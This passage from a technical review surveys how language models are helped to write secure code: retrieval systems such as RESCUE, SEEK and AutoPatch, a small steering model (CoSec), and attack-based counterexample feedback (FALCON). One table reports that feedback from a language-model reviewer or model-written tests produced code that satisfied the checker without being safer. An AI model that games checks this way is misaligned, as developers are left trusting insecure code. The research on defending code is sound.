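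The companies are working on secure code. Veracode mentions Claude Code's security-review command, which uses a specialised prompt, and OpenAI's security products Aardvark and Codex Security. Veracode suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol has learned to choose safer options by default in Python, where many dangerous choices are short and easy to name, but it says none of this explains the jump. Outsiders can measure such a change only after the release, so Santos de Moura and colleagues ask companies to publish secure-and-correct rates for every new model and to compare each weakness class with the previous model's results, because the average can improve while one class gets worse.

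## Supplying current security knowledge when code is written

A developer can also change a model's input instead of its weights. Retrieval finds relevant documents or code examples when a request arrives and adds them to that input. Developers can add to the collection every day, and the method works with models that outsiders cannot fine-tune. Two related approaches also leave the weights unchanged. One changes which tokens the model picks, and the other tests finished code and sends it back for repair.

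In *SecCoder*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) tried a simple form of retrieval. Whenever somebody fixes a vulnerability, the repaired code goes into a store. An embedding model turns each stored program and each new request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system adds the closest stored program to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved security by an average of 12.07% on "unseen" cases, meaning those that SVEN's training had not covered, though their store of 596 secure functions did cover the weakness classes in the test.

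SecCoder helped less with newer models. *RESCUE* retested it on six of them and found that the average secure-and-correct rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. Most of the code in a stored function has nothing to do with security and can distract the model. Two programs that do similar jobs may also have quite different weaknesses.

### From a fix to a stored lesson

RESCUE stores short lessons instead of whole programs. One fix in its collection changed a single line in a web page for managing servers:

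```python
data = yaml.load(classes)        # before: can run code hidden in the text
data = yaml.safe_load(classes)   # after
```

The function around this line is about 50 lines long and mostly handles a database. To extract the lesson, RESCUE first groups its fixes by weakness class. GPT-4o summarises them ten at a time, then summarises the summaries until each class has one set of guidelines and one description of typical causes. A separate program traces which statements in each example depend on one another and keeps only the changed lines and the statements within two dependency steps of them. This shortens the average secure example from 91 lines to 17.

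Suppose a programmer now asks for a function that reads settings from an uploaded YAML file and doesn't mention security. The model first writes a draft and a short description of what could go wrong. RESCUE then searches for relevant weakness classes in two ways. It compares the description with the stored causes, and it looks for classes whose past fixes involved the same library calls as the draft, such as `yaml.load`. It combines the two rankings with this formula:

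Score(d) = ∑ᵢ Vᵢ(d) / (rᵢ(d) + 60)

Here rᵢ(d) is the rank of class d in search i, and Vᵢ(d) is 1 if the class is in the top ten of that search and matches closely enough, and 0 otherwise. A class that ranks first in one search and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, while a class that ranks first in one but doesn't qualify in the other scores about 0.016. A further search within the four best classes also compares the draft with the stored code. The best example and the guidelines for its class then go into the prompt. If nothing matches closely enough, the prompt includes no security text, to avoid distracting the model on ordinary tasks.

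### Reading the examples or training on them

RESCUE draws its lessons from 704 Python, C and C++ examples in SafeCoder's training data, so its results allow a rare comparison between retrieving examples and training on them. The table shows how often the generated code was both secure and correct on CodeGuard+.

| Model | Alone | Trained with SafeCoder | With RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59.7% | 60.3% | 65.6% |
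| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.2% | 56.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% | 52.4% | 56.2% |

Retrieval did better than SafeCoder on all three models, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeCoder because these models were already instruction-tuned. Across all six models in the study, RESCUE gained an average of 6.3 points. (The 4.8 points in the paper's abstract is its lead over the next-best method.) RESCUE also gained 5 to 13 points on the Python, C and C++ tasks in CWEval, which doesn't rely on CodeQL.

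Summarising and shortening the fixes was essential, because two of the three models in the table did worse with the raw fixes in the prompt than with no retrieval. Even the short lessons can make models worse at ordinary programming. GPT-4o-mini solved 54.6% of BigCodeBench's practical programming tasks without RESCUE and 45.2% with it, although the average loss across the six models was only 3.6 points.

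RESCUE's average gain was 8.7 points on weakness classes in its knowledge base and 3.9 points on classes missing from it. For individual models, the gain on missing classes ranged from 0.9 to 6.7 points. One explanation in the paper is that a lesson about one danger helps the model apply what it learned about others in pretraining. That would not help with a class that is also missing from the pretraining data, and all the classes in this test were old.

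### Searching a graph of weaknesses

*SEEK*, released in October 2026, uses related weakness classes more deliberately. It stores 964 real vulnerability fixes in a graph of 969 classes, linked as in MITRE's list. For each fix, a language model extracted the mistake, the lines containing it, a general rule for repairing it and the repaired lines.

One test task is a C program that lists the files in a directory whose name the user supplies. Without help, Gemma 4 31B wrote a program that pasted the name into an `ls` command and ran it, so a malicious name could run other commands. In SEEK, a planner (another call to a language model) first predicts which weaknesses a task might lead to. For each weakness, the planner gives a class number, a likely cause and a few lines of vulnerable code. SEEK then searches only the fixes attached to that class and its subclasses. If it finds none, it searches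 one level further down. SEEK ranks the fixes by their similarity to the planner's vulnerable code (weighted 0.75) and to the predicted cause (weighted 0.25). A selector discards irrelevant results and can rerun the planner once.

SEEK raised Gemma 4 31B's secure-and-correct rate on CodeGuard+ from 64.7% to 77.4%, and raised four other models' rates by 4.5 to 8.3 points. However, the share of Gemma's programs that worked fell from 93.6% to 89.6%. Searching all the fixes at once, without the graph, still gave Gemma a secure-and-correct rate of 73.4%, so most of its gain came from having relevant examples and only part came from the graph.

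For 23 of the tasks, covering 13 weakness classes, the graph had no fix attached to the task's class. SEEK scored 85.2% on these tasks, which the paper presents as evidence of strong generalisation. But the paper doesn't report Gemma's score on them without SEEK, so the size of any gain is unknown. These tasks were probably easier, since the overall score implies that SEEK scored only about 75% on the other 71, where it had matching fixes. SEEK may also have added nothing to some of the 23. A class at the bottom of MITRE's hierarchy has no subclasses to search, and when the search finds nothing, the model gets only the original request.

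Among the 13 classes, SEEK scored lowest on log injection (60%) and HTTP response splitting (50%), the weaknesses that persisted through almost every model upgrade in the previous section. Adding a few fixes for each would be an easy way to test how much a direct match helps.

### Matching code to recent vulnerabilities

RESCUE and SEEK mainly teach models about classes of weakness. AutoPatch, Seo and colleagues' repair system, covers individual disclosed vulnerabilities and checks code after the model has written it. Its database holds the 75 recent vulnerabilities from their test of GPT-4o, including the Linux zram flaw.

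AutoPatch compares new code with each database entry in four ways and adds up the results:

S = w₁ · keywords + w₂ · description + w₃ · variables + w₄ · functions

The first two terms compare what the programs are for. The other two compare the roles of variables and functions, ignoring their names, because the same mistake can occur in unrelated software. Training sets the four weights so that the correct vulnerability outscores the others. A language model then receives the best match, with an explanation of the flaw, and determines whether the new code has it too. If so, it writes a repair, and the check runs again.

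In a demonstration, a model wrote a plug-in loader for an image-processing program. The loader released a plug-in from memory but left it on a list of active plug-ins. AutoPatch matched this bug to CVE-2024-27530, a flaw in an otherwise largely unrelated program, a WebAssembly interpreter that released a module without removing it from a similar list.

AutoPatch found the right vulnerability for 90.4% of the test programs. With GPT-4o, it detected vulnerable code with an F1 score of 89.5% and correctly repaired 95.0% of the vulnerable programs. Without a retrieved example, the repair rate was 46.4%. The matching test was fairly easy because every program was based on one of the database's 75 entries. A real database would need tens of thousands of entries, and most new code would match none of them.

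Seo and colleagues put the cost of covering all 75 vulnerabilities with AutoPatch at $5.70, compared with $37 to $304 for fine-tuning GPT-4o, depending on how often and how thoroughly a developer retrains it. The claim that AutoPatch is more than 50 times cheaper applies only to the most expensive schedule, which retrains the model from scratch after every five vulnerabilities. AutoPatch is about 6.5 times cheaper than the least expensive schedule. The comparison covers only cost, not whether a fine-tuned model would have written safer code.

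### Steering with a smaller model

*CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) puts the security knowledge in a second, much smaller model. This helper trains on secure and insecure code, then runs alongside the main model. At each token, a rule uses the helper's predictions to shift the main model's choice towards safer code. In the mailing-list example, this might make the main model less likely to begin an f-string inside a database command. Both models must divide text into the same tokens, so the helper usually comes from the same model family as the main model.

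A developer would need to retrain only the helper to cover a new weakness. The original paper reports that CoSec improved the average security rate of six models by 5% to 37%. Sun and colleagues found much smaller gains when they tested it on six models, most of them newer.

| Main model | Size of helper | Security rate alone | Security rate with CoSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 67.7% | 74.8% |
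| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1 billion | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.3 billion | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| CodeGen-6B | 350 million | 66.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 500 million | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 500 million | 74.1% | 64.2% |

Sun and colleagues blame helpers that are too small to recognise a vulnerability in complicated code. A weak helper may also discourage harmless tokens, which leads the main model to choose worse ones. The largest helper produced the largest gain, but CodeGen-6B also improved with a helper about one seventeenth its size. The RESCUE paper gives clearer evidence that a weak helper can do more harm to a stronger model, because it tests the same 500-million-parameter helper with two models. The secure-and-correct rate rose by 1.6 points for the 7B model and fell by 17.4 points for the 32B one, mostly because far fewer of the 32B model's programs worked.

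Running both models also makes writing code two to three times slower. If the helper is large enough to be reliable, there is much less reason to use a separate model.

### Showing the model a successful attack

FALCON, the attack-based system from the section on reinforcement learning, can also give feedback to a coding agent while it works. When an attack succeeds, the agent receives a counterexample containing the attack script, a record of what happened and the reason it counts as a violation. The agent then revises its code and FALCON attacks it again, for up to five rounds.

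Le and colleagues compared this with other feedback, using GPT-5.4-mini on CWEval. The middle column shows how much more code looked secure according to the feedback itself. The last column shows the change in the secure-and-correct rate on CWEval's own tests, which the agent never saw.

| Feedback | Judged secure by that feedback | Secure and correct on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples (FALCON) | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
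| CodeQL alerts | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Tests with expected answers, written by a language model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With counterexamples, the rate rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The last two kinds of feedback led to code that satisfied the checker but was no safer, as often happened with the analyser-guided generation described in an earlier section.

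The gains were smaller on existing projects. SusVibes has 186 Python tasks that involve changing a whole repository. With FALCON, GPT-5.4's rate of passing the benchmark's security criteria rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, and three other models gained 3.2 to 4.8 points. The code's functionality did not decline for any of the four models.

A counterexample comes from the behaviour of the new code, so it doesn't depend on an advisory about a particular product. But the attacking model still has to generate the attack, and the 21 hand-written detectors cover known weaknesses. A language model evaluates the results that the detectors can't settle, and it might detect an unfamiliar flaw. Le and colleagues did not test this on weaknesses discovered after the model's training.

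### Where retrieval can fail

Retrieval can help only with flaws that somebody has already described. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that AutoPatch cannot handle a vulnerability with no precedent in its database. Publication can also lag behind discovery. Google withholds details of serious Chrome flaws until users have had time to update, which is partly why only 10 of AutoPatch's 75 entries concern Chrome.

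The search must then match the lesson to the task, which often depends on the same outdated knowledge that retrieval is supposed to correct. SEEK's planner has to name a weakness class before the search begins. A planner whose training ended before MITRE listed prompt injection as CWE-1427 may not produce that number, even if the graph contains a good example. It might name ordinary command injection instead, and the search would then reach CWE-1427 as a subclass. RESCUE's search for library calls is less vulnerable to this problem, because if the draft calls a function with a newly discovered flaw, the function's name can be enough to retrieve the warning, even if the model hasn't identified the risk.

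Finally, the model has to follow the retrieved text when that text contradicts what the model learned in training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, studied such conflicts in vulnerability records. Of the roughly 200,000 vulnerabilities disclosed over a decade, more than 30,000 have records that later changed, so a model may have learned an old version. The researchers asked models about the changes and used direct preference optimisation to train two small models to prefer the new version of a record to the old one. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the last column is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved text supports.

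| Model and method | Correctness | Supported by retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no retrieval | 0.32 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, preference training only | 0.26 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple retrieval | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, improved retrieval | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, improved retrieval and preference training | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 8B, improved retrieval and preference training | 0.88 | 0.76 |

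Simple retrieval failed because it rarely found the right record. CVEs with neighbouring numbers often have similar descriptions, and when the search returned the wrong text, GPT-4o-mini's answers largely agreed with it. The improved search put more weight on exact words, including the CVE number, and correctness rose sharply. Even then, the retrieved text supported only about half of GPT-4o-mini's claims. The rest may have come from the model's older knowledge, though some could have been harmless background.

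The models with preference training kept closer to the text. But Zhou and colleagues did not test Llama or Mistral with the improved search but without preference training, so the difference could be due to the models themselves. Preference training without retrieval did not improve correctness. The study also tested answers to questions rather than code, and a model that can describe a new warning may still write the old code.

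Some evidence suggests that code models follow current information when it is specific enough. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' library study, for example, models used far fewer vulnerable library versions when the prompt supplied suitable ones. A version number leaves the model much less to interpret than a general rule about handling untrusted text in prompts would.

### Retrieval compared with training

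A retrieval database is much faster to update than a model. A developer can add a lesson on the day an advisory appears, without retraining the model or checking whether retraining made it worse at something else, and can delete the lesson if it turns out to be wrong. The same database can also serve several models, including a replacement from a different family.

These systems add time to every request. RESCUE took about 11 seconds per task with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, including 3 seconds for a first draft that was roughly what the model would have written anyway. With DeepSeek-V3 it took 31 seconds instead of 13. SEEK took 22 to 32 seconds. The searches are quick, and extra calls to a language model take up most of the time. The delay matters little for an agent that works for an hour, but it makes these systems too slow for a tool that completes a line as somebody types. A fine-tuned model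 with the same number of weights runs as fast as the original.

A database can hold facts that would be hard to train into a model reliably, such as which release of a library is dangerous, while training can give a model a habit that applies even when the search finds nothing. SecPI's models, for example, look for dangers in every task, whether or not anyone has stored a lesson about them.

A few researchers have combined the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues found that adding SecCoder's retrieved example to models with SVEN's secure prefix improved security further. Zhou and colleagues also got their best results by combining the approaches, and Sun and colleagues report that CoSec can add to the gains from their edited models. None of these studies paired retrieval with a model trained to reason about security. Such a model might make a better planner for SEEK, since it would already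 be trained to check for security risks, and the database could supply knowledge missing from its training.
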